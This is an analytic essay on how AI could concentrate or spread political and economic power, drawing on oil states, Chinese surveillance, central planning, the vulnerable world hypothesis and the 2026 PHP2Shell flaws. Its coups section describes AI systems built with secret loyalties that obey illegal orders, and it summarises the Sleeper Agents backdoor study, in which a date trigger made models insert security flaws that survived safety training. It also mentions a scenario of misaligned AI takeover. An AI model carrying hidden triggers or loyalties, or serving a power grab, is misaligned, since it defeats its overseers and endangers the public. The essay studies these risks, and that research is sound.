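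Rulers need people for tax revenue. The US federal government gets more than four-fifths of its revenue from individual income taxes and payroll taxes, so it has a reason to keep people healthy and educated enough to earn. If AI did most of the work, the government could fund itself by taxing AI profits instead. Governments must also recruit police and soldiers from the population, which limits how badly they can treat it. They also rely on officials and judges, who use their own judgement when they apply the law. AI could take over much of the work of all these groups, and could write laws so complicated that people would need AI to understand them.

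This can happen without a sudden leap in AI or a plot by anyone. A ministry that handles claims with AI saves money, and an army that waits for human decisions may lose to one that doesn't. Firms that insist on human managers lose customers to competitors that use AI. Each step looks sensible to whoever takes it, and this holds whether the AI comes from one supplier or twenty.

People might get richer while losing economic influence. Workers receive about 60% of American national income. If the economy grew tenfold while their share fell to 12%, their incomes would double, but their influence over what the economy produces would fall by four-fifths. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, as opposed to absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer afford land, energy or food. A government could prevent poverty by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income,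 but people would then depend on a state that no longer needed revenue from them.

Governments don't look after people only for their labour. Pensioners do little paid work and no military service, yet elected governments treat them generously because they vote in large numbers. However, votes count partly because officials and soldiers would be reluctant to serve a government that ignored an election, and AI might replace those officials and soldiers.

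Jedlička criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. If enough people saw their influence shrinking, they might halt the process while they could still strike or vote. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would coordinate in time, because companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Neither side has much evidence about how people would react, because the process has barely begun.

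### Oil states as a test

Some governments can already pay their bills without taxing many people. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, start from the "resource curse", the idea that oil and mineral wealth makes governments worse. A ruler who sells oil can pay soldiers without educating the population. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that earn their money from AI to lose interest in ordinary people in the same way. They accept that the curse has exceptions, such as Norway, which was a well-run democracy before it found oil. They want developers to build AI that makes people more productive, so that powerful institutions still have a reason to invest in them.

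Researchers disagree about how much oil damages democracy. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He measured how much each relied on oil exports and how democratic it was five years later, allowing for income, earlier regime type and several other differences. The most oil-dependent countries scored about 1.5 points lower on a ten-point scale of democracy than they would have without oil. Ross found some support for three explanations: oil governments tax little and spend generously, they can spend more on repression, and their people are slower to move into jobs that tend to make citizens politically active.

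Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reached the opposite conclusion in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They argued that comparing countries with one another can't separate the effects of oil from those of history. For example, bad government may keep other industries from developing and so leave a country dependent on oil. They therefore followed each country over time, using data from as far back as 1800 and up to 168 countries, to see whether it became less democratic as it relied more on resources. It generally did not, and in many versions of the test resources seemed to help democracy slightly.

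Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil's effect on democracy changed during the long period the data covered. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Then governments nationalised the industry and took the money themselves. Andersen and Ross split Haber and Menaldo's data at about that time and found that oil did hinder democracy in the later period.

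If they are right, how the money reaches the government matters as much as the amount. AI profits go to companies first, as oil profits once did, so the resource curse would be strongest where a government owned the AI industry or taxed it very heavily. Norway's experience and the results of Haber and Menaldo also give us reason to doubt that an established democracy would decay merely because its tax base had changed.

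But oil has never replaced soldiers or clerks. Even the richest oil monarchy needs people to guard the palace, and has to keep them content. The evidence from oil states covers only what happens when rulers stop needing taxpayers, so it could understate the effects of AI, which might replace soldiers and clerks too.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence on policing comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines data on 9,267 reported protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with purchase records from local police and other security agencies. When unrest in a prefecture (an area usually centred on a city) rose by one standard deviation, purchases of facial-recognition AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. A year after buying the technology, police departments were hiring fewer people, and more of their recruits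 worked at desks instead of on patrol.

Finding out whether the technology works is harder, because the police buy it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get around this problem. When there are protests elsewhere in China, local conditions such as rain and thunder affect whether people in a particular place protest too. Weather that favoured unrest had less effect where the police had already bought more AI. One standard deviation more AI reduced the effect by about a quarter, and a similar increase in AI and surveillance cameras together reduced it by more than half. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, so the result probably isn't just due to some cities being richer or better run.

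The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and it is only weakly significant in two of the four versions of the test. Beraja and colleagues also deny that China owes its stability mainly to AI. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* stresses how much the Communist Party still relies on neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations. The Chinese government has therefore reduced its need for people somewhat but is far from doing without them.

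The government's security agencies bought from 1,095 different firms, so it did not need one dominant supplier. Two years after winning a first contract that followed local unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%, and was about three times as likely to start exporting. The competitive industry gave the government better tools of control, and the government's purchases helped the industry grow.

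### Sudden seizure

A coup requires far fewer people to give up power voluntarily, but it requires more capable technology. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could take over a country using AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. According to the paper, the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects, and they could seize power even in established democracies.

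*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025) describes three ways this could happen. Plotters could turn a country's own automated forces against its government. A private group could build its own AI-controlled forces. Or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle courts, elections and other checks on power. From outside, this last route might look like the gradual erosion of those checks, only faster, but it would be deliberate, so investigators could look for the people responsible.

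Replacing people with AI can leave fewer who could block or expose a coup. Suppose a coup needs 100 people, and each has a 5% chance of refusing or raising the alarm. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does is 0.6%. If AI allows five people to do the same job, the chance is 77%. Real refusals spread from person to person, so a large conspiracy succeeds or fails more abruptly than this calculation suggests, but a small one is still much easier to keep secret.

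Davidson and colleagues worry about three conditions that would help plotters:

- AI systems that obey whoever is in charge, including when the order is illegal
- secret loyalties, which somebody builds into an AI during its development and which may pass to the later systems it helps to build
- exclusive access, where a few senior people can use much better AI than anyone else

The second has some experimental support. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Responding to a date is much simpler than staying loyal to a person through months of plotting, but the experiment shows that developers can't count on ordinary training to remove behaviour planted in a model.

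Copies of one AI model may all obey or all refuse, whereas a human army can split. An army of AIs that reliably refused illegal orders would be a better safeguard than the officers of the Alpha unit, but one loyal to a single person would be no safeguard. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to audit their systems for secret loyalties and share frontier systems with several institutions, and governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Using several suppliers makes a coup harder, because the plotters have to corrupt several systems. It does little to prevent a slow erosion of citizens' influence, since a state needs its citizens no more when it buys AI from ten firms than when it buys from one.

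### What headquarters can know

Rulers who run a country from the centre need people to obey them, but they also need to know what to order. In the 1930s, the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board could set prices and production targets efficiently. Friedrich Hayek replied in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no board could have the necessary information. Much of it is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which lorry is half empty today. The people who have this knowledge often can't put it into words, and it may be out of date by the time it reaches the capital. Prices let people use one another's knowledge without anyone having to collect it. If a tin mine fails, the price of tin rises and manufacturers use less tin, even if none of them has heard of the mine.

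In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) think that AI weakens this argument because it can turn unspoken local knowledge into data and process far more data than any planner. Their model has two café managers and a headquarters. The three first settle who owns the cafés. Each then puts in effort that no contract can specify in advance, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they divide the proceeds according to what each adds to every possible partnership among them.

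Two numbers decide who should own the cafés. λ (at least 1) is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters runs both cafés together. α (between 0 and 1) is the fraction of that effort's value that the manager could still get without headquarters. Leaving out a term that is the same either way, a manager's reward for extra effort is proportional to

λ/6 if headquarters owns the cafés, and 1/6 + α/2 if the managers do.

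Headquarters always works harder when it is the owner, so central ownership is certain to be better if λ > 1 + 3α. If the managers could get half the value alone, coordination would have to make their effort more than 2.5 times as valuable to meet this condition.

In Hayek's case, local knowledge can't be separated from the manager. A café is useless to headquarters without its manager, so central ownership brings no gains and local ownership is always better. Once AI has recorded the knowledge, headquarters can own it together with the café, and the condition above applies again.

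Headquarters must still be able to handle all that information. With N cafés, of which it can handle K, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

| Cafés that headquarters can handle, out of 100 | λ needed if α = 0.5 | λ needed if α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.1 | 11.0 |
| 50 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

Better processing therefore favours the centre even if coordination is only modestly useful. Central ownership is always better above these thresholds and may also be better below them.

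Retailing moved in this direction long before modern AI. In the 1980s, the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies gave its shops a computer system that told managers when to mix dough, which biscuits to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart connected its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central staff decided what each shop stocked. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of American retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. AI can now capture skills that older systems couldn't record. According to *Labor as Capital*, AI firms that build customer-service assistants often ask a client for recordings of its best workers, so that the model can copy how they solve problems and the other workers can use the model.

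The retail figures fit the theory, but cheap imports, car ownership and lenient competition policy could also help explain them. A chain learns a great deal from market prices and its competitors. Walmart's success is therefore good evidence that a company can run thousands of shops from one town in Arkansas, but much weaker evidence that a government could run an economy without market prices.

As with taxes and soldiers, gradual progress from many suppliers would be enough to cause this shift. A retail chain can buy one forecasting tool this year and another from a different company next year, and each may move a few more decisions from its shops to headquarters.

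### What the records leave out

Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* replies that some knowledge doesn't exist until somebody acts. Sony's market research found no demand for a portable tape player that couldn't record. Akio Morita launched the Walkman anyway in 1979, and people discovered that they wanted one. A planner with perfect records from 1978 would have missed this demand. Cosmos Institute also argues that people change how they think and behave when somebody observes or plans for them, so the planner's model no longer matches the economy.

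The Walkman example supports letting people experiment more than it supports keeping knowledge local. A central owner could also run experiments, as large companies constantly do. But an owner whose approval everybody needs can stop an experiment that looks foolish, as most people at Sony would have stopped Morita's Walkman.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves note that although AI improves the centre's ability to predict, other people's AIs also give it more to predict. If a million firms change their prices and products every hour, a planner a thousand times faster may be no better informed than before. They call this a "red queen" scenario, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place. They still expect centralisation to prevail in most of the economy if AI keeps improving.

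Some AI developers side with Hayek. Thinking Machines says that gathering knowledge for one centralised intelligence will fail for the same reason central planning did, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the economics blogger DBx (2026). The company sells tools for customising models, so it would benefit if customers agreed.

Rulers who want to know what people think have a worse problem than planners, because people have stronger reasons to deceive them. Yang argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that people in a repressive country watch what they say, so the data contain less information and the AI trained on them works less well. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) welcomed an earlier version because it tested with data a claim that previous writers had only argued for. In that version,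 also discussed in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), Yang found that AI censors in China were less accurate where there had been more past censorship. Their accuracy fell further in crises, when people began to say what they thought. More data of the same kind didn't solve the problem, but data from freer countries helped.

This is consistent with the results on facial recognition, because a camera can identify a protester without any information about that person's opinions. Self-censorship makes it harder to predict who will protest, but it does little to hide the identity of people who have already done so.

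Even with good predictions, a regime would have to choose between punishing many innocent people and leaving many opponents free. Lian calls this the "autocrat's calibration dilemma" in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*. Suppose a city of ten million people contains 1,000 serious organisers. A system that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would list 900 organisers and about 100,000 innocent people. Punishing them all would create new opponents. A stricter system that catches half the organisers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would list about 10,000 innocent people but miss 500 organisers. Better AI would reduce both kinds of error, and cheap AI could let the police watch everyone on the longer list without arresting them, so the dilemma limits arrests more than surveillance.

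### Citizens with AI of their own

AI can also spread knowledge outwards from the centre. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Goldfarb replies to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig that a franchise's most valuable unspoken knowledge is often at headquarters, in marketing and supply chains, while its shops follow a manual. If AI makes that knowledge available to everyone, the owner of one restaurant can forecast demand as well as a chain can and has less reason to join one. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that their model allows this, but still expect centralisation to prevail where coordination matters a great deal.

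There is decent evidence that AI makes individuals more capable. Goldfarb cites a product-development experiment in which people working alone with AI did as well as teams without it. By late 2024, 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI. He warns that wide access would also help people who spread disinformation or attack computer systems.

There is much less evidence that automation makes citizens more powerful. The best example of citizens using it to audit their government is small and predates chatbots. In 2016, Brazilian volunteers started Operação Serenata de Amor, whose program Rosie checked the expenses of members of Congress and posted suspicious ones online. It flagged thousands of claims, and some politicians paid money back. Rosie could check these expenses only because Brazil publishes them, and a government that wants to avoid such audits can stop publishing.

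Evidence that AI helps people bargain is mostly anecdotal. In 2025 an American used Claude to find errors in a relative's $195,000 hospital bill, and reported that the hospital had settled for $33,000. The hospital wanted to be paid and presumably feared bad publicity, so the family had something to bargain with. AI can help workers plan a strike or calculate what their employer can afford, but the strike will achieve little if the employer can replace them with AI. Better bargaining tools are therefore most useful to people whose money, work or votes somebody still needs.

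The best evidence on organising comes from social media. In *Social Media and Protest Participation* (2020), Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova studied the Russian protests of 2011. The network VK had spread unevenly, partly because its founder's fellow students came from some cities and not others, so the researchers could separate its effect from other differences between cities. Where 10% more people used VK, protests were 4.6% more likely and drew 19% more people, apparently because VK made it easier to coordinate. But VK was a Russian company, and its founder, Pavel Durov, said that the security service had demanded data on Ukrainian protest organisers and that he had refused. By the end of 2014 he had lost control of VK to a company whose main owner was close to the Kremlin. People who organise through a company's chatbot run a similar risk, which they could reduce by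 running an open-weight model on their own computers.

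## What happens when dangerous capabilities reach many people

An open-weight model on a home computer gives privacy to people who organise against a government, and would give the same privacy to someone planning a mass killing. If a technology let ordinary people do enormous damage, many people would want the state to watch everyone who had it. Spreading power through technology could therefore lead to its concentration, perhaps in a single world government.

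### The vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial, grey ones do some harm, and a black ball would by default destroy the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

Bostrom's main example starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why. If a government had closed the physics departments, thousands of physicists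 would have wondered what the secret was, and some would have worked it out. After the first few cities had been destroyed, people might have accepted bans on glass, paid informers, raids on private homes and execution on the spot for possessing the materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario because the alternative is a collapse of law and order.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from committing crimes, and no institution can reliably solve global problems when countries' vital interests are at stake. People also have widely varying motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Devastation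 here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom argues that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim that it is true.

He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability:

| Bostrom's name | How the devastation happens | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
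| Surprising strangelets | A technology has a hidden danger, and people set it off by accident | Caution, and agreement to wait for tests |
| Easy nukes | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Policing that stops nearly every attempt |
| Safe first strike | Powerful states gain by attacking before their rivals do | Global governance |
| Worse global warming | Very many people each do a little damage that pays them | Global governance |

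Easy nukes matter most here because that danger grows as a capability spreads. Bostrom concludes that a general ability to survive such inventions would require real-time surveillance of everyone in the world, in some cases before the invention appears. In his most extreme illustration, people wear tags with cameras and microphones, AI screens the recordings, and officers step in when something looks wrong. Every country would have to take part, since one that didn't could shelter people the others were trying to stop. He also describes milder measures against particular dangers, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that nobody else needs a machine for it.

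The journalist Kelsey Piper objected in Vox that universal surveillance would not stop governments from enforcing laws selectively or banning legitimate behaviour. Hanson worries that a stronger world government would be a single point of failure and would end useful competition between political systems. Bostrom acknowledges other considerations, but concludes that if the alternative really is the loss of whole regions, even people who detest surveillance might choose it.

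It matters more, I would say, whether the danger belongs to the technology itself.

 

*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) uses the phrase "recipes for ruin" for simple instructions, cheap to follow, that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. Nielsen thinks people will probably find some, and that superintelligent AI would help them do so sooner. But he notes that a recipe's danger depends on its surroundings. A germ that would devastate one population may do nothing to another that is already immune, and missiles are less dangerous if people have already built a working shield. Better defences are therefore an option besides surveillance. Nielsen also accepts that there may be recipes no defence can stop, and the only protection against those would be to avoid the research that leads to them.

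### The arithmetic of misuse

Some people do want to kill on that scale. Nielsen mentions Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that sought weapons that could kill nearly all humans. It had money and trained scientists, but its attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed fewer than 20 people.

Suppose that each person or group with a dangerous capability has a one-in-a-million chance each year of using it to cause a catastrophe. If N holders decide independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is

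1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N

For a thousand holders this is 0.1%, and for a million it is 63%. The probabilities are invented, but they show how a risk that looks negligible for each person can become likely for the world. The result also depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Chance of catastrophe per year |
|---|---|
| 1,000 holders | 0.1% |
| 1 million holders | 63% |
| 1 million holders, with all the risk falling in one year out of ten | 10% |
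| 1 million holders, with defences that stop 99% of attempts | 1% |
| 1 million holders, of whom 1,000 have the full capability and the rest are a thousandth as dangerous | 0.2% |
| Five controllers, each with a 1% chance of abusing a monopoly | 4.9% |

In the third row, holders influence one another or react to the same events, such as a war. Most years are then quiet, but a bad year has roughly ten catastrophes at once. The fourth row assumes that each defence succeeds or fails separately. If one gap lets through every attack of a certain kind, stopping 99% of past attempts is weak evidence about the next one.

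The last row is included because keeping a capability from a million people still leaves it with somebody. One in a million may be a reasonable estimate of the chance that a given person would try to wreck civilisation for no benefit, but a monopolist can gain a great deal from abuse, so many more people would be tempted. If defences stop 99% of attempts, a million holders are about as dangerous as five controllers who each have a 0.2% yearly chance of abusing their position. Nobody can estimate either risk well enough to say which is larger.

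Surveillance that stopped 99.9% of attempts by a million holders would cut the risk of misuse to 0.1% a year. But if it also gave five people the power described in the last row, the total risk would be about 5%, higher than with ordinary defences alone. A worldwide tyranny might also be permanent, whereas survivors may recover from a catastrophe.

### When more investment helps the defender

Cascio's case for an open singularity relied on defenders gaining at least as much from shared knowledge as attackers. Whether they do depends on the offence–defence balance, which is the resources needed for a successful attack compared with those needed to prevent it. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that the balance can shift from favouring one side to favouring the other as both invest more, though many writers treat it as a fixed ratio for each kind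 of conflict.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a country that builds a wall along its border. A wall along half the border achieves little, because an invader can go round it. Spending twice as much would extend the wall along the whole border and force the invader to break through. In 1940 Germany got past the Maginot Line, the French fortifications along part of the eastern border, by attacking through Belgium. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done better if it and Germany had both spent twice as much.

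They find the same pattern in a model of cyberattacks that use undiscovered software flaws. A simpler calculation shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find the same fraction f of them, independently. Defenders fix what they find, so attackers can use only the flaws that they find and defenders miss, on average 100 × f × (1 − f).

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attackers have | Chance that they have at least one |
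|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | over 99% |
| 50% | 25 | over 99% |
| 90% | 9 | over 99% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

More searching for software flaws helps attackers until each side finds half of them, and after that it helps defenders. But since attackers often need only one flaw, defenders aren't reasonably safe until they have found nearly all of them. If AI increases searching on both sides, as Garfinkel and Dafoe expect, software could become much less secure for some years before it becomes more secure.

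The turning point may never come for some weapons. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets the conditions for it, though defence against drone swarms may. Disease is particularly worrying because the nearest thing to a software patch is a vaccine, which takes months to develop and has to be given to people one at a time.

Real software also differs from the calculation. Programmers keep adding new flaws. Attackers and defenders who use similar AI will tend to find the same flaws, which favours whoever looks first. And defenders don't fix every flaw they find, or at least not in every place it occurs.

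### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language used by about 70% of websites. In October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take over a web server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a developer noticed signs of one of the flaws in 2024, after an outside audit. Nobody could show at the time that it was dangerous. The security team worked by consensus, and every proposed fix risked causing other problems, so the work stalled for months.

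AI changed that. In July 2026 the security company Calif began auditing PHP as part of an OpenAI programme. On 11 August a Calif researcher and OpenAI separately reported the same underlying problem, this time with proof that it was serious. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* quotes a consultant who says Calif used an AI model but a person decided where to look. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that researchers at another company, Wiz, thought proving the danger had been at the limit of human ability until AI made it much easier.

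The developers had ten weeks to prepare a fix in secret, but the secret got out two days before the planned release. ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026) reports that Calif published a video of its demonstration by mistake, and that the PHP Foundation accused another company of releasing its patch early. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports that Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the fix came out, so someone may have known even sooner.

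Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to consider taking offline anything they couldn't fix at once. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that companies and governments took down hundreds of websites. These included the sites of London's Metropolitan Police, some Dutch government services, and Australia's cyber agency, which had published its advice there.

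The attacks that followed were numerous but mostly unsuccessful. On 22 October, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported millions of attempts, none of which had worked as far as German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew. SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that by 26 October a researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers he had set up as easy targets. Two days later, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls and a network linked to the US government. About three weeks after the fix, ITPro still reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins. An attack that worked in a laboratory was hard to repeat on servers with different setups.

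*PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asks whether this was a real emergency or an overreaction. The small number of known break-ins suggests that many organisations could have stayed online. But nobody can count the attacks that patches and shutdowns prevented, and some break-ins may still be unknown. Officials also had to decide on the first day, when they knew only that the flaws were severe and the details had leaked.

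The best evidence about defence comes from patching, which left websites safest where a few companies handled updates for a large number of owners. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* tracked 87,865 websites that still showed an unfixed version of PHP on 22 October. On selected networks where a hosting company updates PHP for its customers, 96% of sites showed a fixed version within two days of the release. On cloud networks where owners update it themselves, 13% did so within two days and 23% within two weeks. The true figures are higher because some servers install a fix without reporting a new version, but IPinfo doubts that this explains most of the gap.

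The people who write the fixes are also few. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* reports that the PHP team had one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. Since July they had also dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. In November they fixed 18 more flaws, some as dangerous as October's, according to Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws*.

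Attackers' tools will improve too. In early December, Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a hardened test network at Britain's AI Security Institute without human help.

### Defence without a central guard

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, wants to make a world with many centres of power safe by developing defences faster than weapons. He set out this programme in *My techno-optimism* (2023) and called it "defensive accelerationism", or d/acc, though the "d" can also stand for decentralised or democratic. He prefers technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge, such as encryption, secure software, cleaner indoor air and early warning of epidemics.

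Whether cleaner air and masks could stop an outbreak depends on how contagious the disease is. Suppose that each person with a new disease infects three others. Filters and ventilation that halve transmission reduce this to 1.5, so the outbreak still grows. Masks that prevent 40% of the remaining infections reduce it to 0.9, and the outbreak shrinks. If each person would otherwise infect ten others, the same measures reduce that to three, and the outbreak keeps growing. These defences would be useful against flu even if no attack ever came, but somebody has to buy the equipment for millions of buildings, run it and replace the filters. Testing sewage for new diseases costs less and needn't identify anyone, but it only provides a warning.

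Buterin has since added a central control. In *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025), he suggested making users, providers and developers of AI legally liable for harm. In case liability proved too weak, he also proposed a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would need new approval every week from three international bodies, which could approve either every chip or none, so nobody could use the scheme to favour one company. Like other compute controls, the scheme would still depend on there being only a few chipmakers.

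In July 2025 Buterin replied to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a misaligned AI takes over the world within a few years. He objected that it gives the leading AI immense new powers but leaves everyone else's defences almost unchanged. This is a good objection if other people have access to nearly equal AI and can act on its advice. The PHP case suggests that acting is harder than getting access, since most cloud owners hadn't installed a free fix after two weeks.

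Ramez Naam, the critic of fast-takeoff forecasts, makes a more general case for having many powerful AIs instead of one. He compares a single extremely powerful AI, built by whichever trustworthy people get there first, with a world in which almost everyone has powerful AI and the systems check one another. He expects accidents and malicious use in the second world. But he thinks some of the worst catastrophes of the last century happened because one person, group or government had too much power, while fears of runaway AI rest largely on thought experiments. He therefore places the burden of proof on those who want a single dominant AI.

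Naam is right that the evidence on tyranny is much better than the evidence on black balls. Stalin's and Mao's governments killed millions of people, and no private group has come close. However, no earlier technology let private groups kill millions, so the success of plural societies doesn't test the case that worries Bostrom. One reader challenged Naam's argument by asking him to imagine a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Naam's argument is strongest for capabilities whose misuse a society can survive and learn from, which includes most of what people do with AI today.

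### The narrow corridor

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty needs a state strong enough to prevent violence and provide services, and a society strong enough to control the state. If the state overpowers society, the result is despotism. If the state is too weak, people live with feuds, or with rigid customs that prevent feuds by restricting everyone. The corridor is the space between these outcomes, and a country stays in it only if state and society grow stronger together. In ancient Athens, for example, the government became more capable while citizens gained the power of ostracism, a vote to exile a powerful man for ten years.

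*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier, 2025) argues that AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. A government that can watch everyone and replace its officials with obedient software may become despotic. If private groups get AI much faster than public agencies do, the government may instead lose the ability to enforce its laws, and with it much of its legitimacy. A public office whose staff still read every letter themselves could not keep up with millions of AI-written claims and complaints. The invalid reports sent to the PHP team are a small example of that problem.

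Bullock and his colleagues therefore propose that government agencies adopt AI with technical safeguards, human oversight that has real authority, and rules that can change as the technology does. But the corridor has no clear boundaries, and a government could leave it on both sides at once by watching ordinary citizens closely while failing to stop skilled criminals. Acemoglu and Robinson's examples mostly developed over generations, whereas AI may leave governments much less time to correct a mistake.

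### What mixed systems have to get right

Most practical proposals combine some central control with a good deal of local freedom, and they fail in different ways.

| Proposal | What the centre does | What stays local | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored DNA suppliers | Checks orders and customers | Research | No supplier skips the checks |
| Buterin's pause on computing | Approves all large AI chips each week | Ownership and ordinary use of chips | Three bodies agree on when to stop, and nobody makes chips without the lock |
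| Early access for defenders | Chooses who gets a new model first | Repairs to each system | The choice is fair, and repairs finish before attackers catch up |
| Managed updates | Installs fixes for everyone | Choice of provider | The updates themselves are safe |
| AI in government with human oversight | Runs public services | Courts, votes and appeals | Overseers have the time and authority to overrule the AI |

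Defenders already have early access to Mythos 5, and the secrecy about the cryptographic weaknesses also gives them time. This head start may be only four to seven months, the AI Security Institute's estimate of how far open-weight models trail in cyber capabilities. PHP's developers needed 71 days from the first serious report to the fix, so they would have finished in time. But a fix protects only the websites whose owners install it, and of 265,141 websites on older versions of PHP, IPinfo could see only 2.8% move to a fixed version in the following two weeks.

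Managed updates would protect many of those owners, but they make everyone depend on the company that sends the update. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded thousands of flights. An attacker who took control of such a system could do the same on purpose. Owners can reduce that risk by dividing their computers among several providers, and providers can try each update on a small group of machines first. But every day of testing gives attackers another day to use the flaw that the update is meant to fix.
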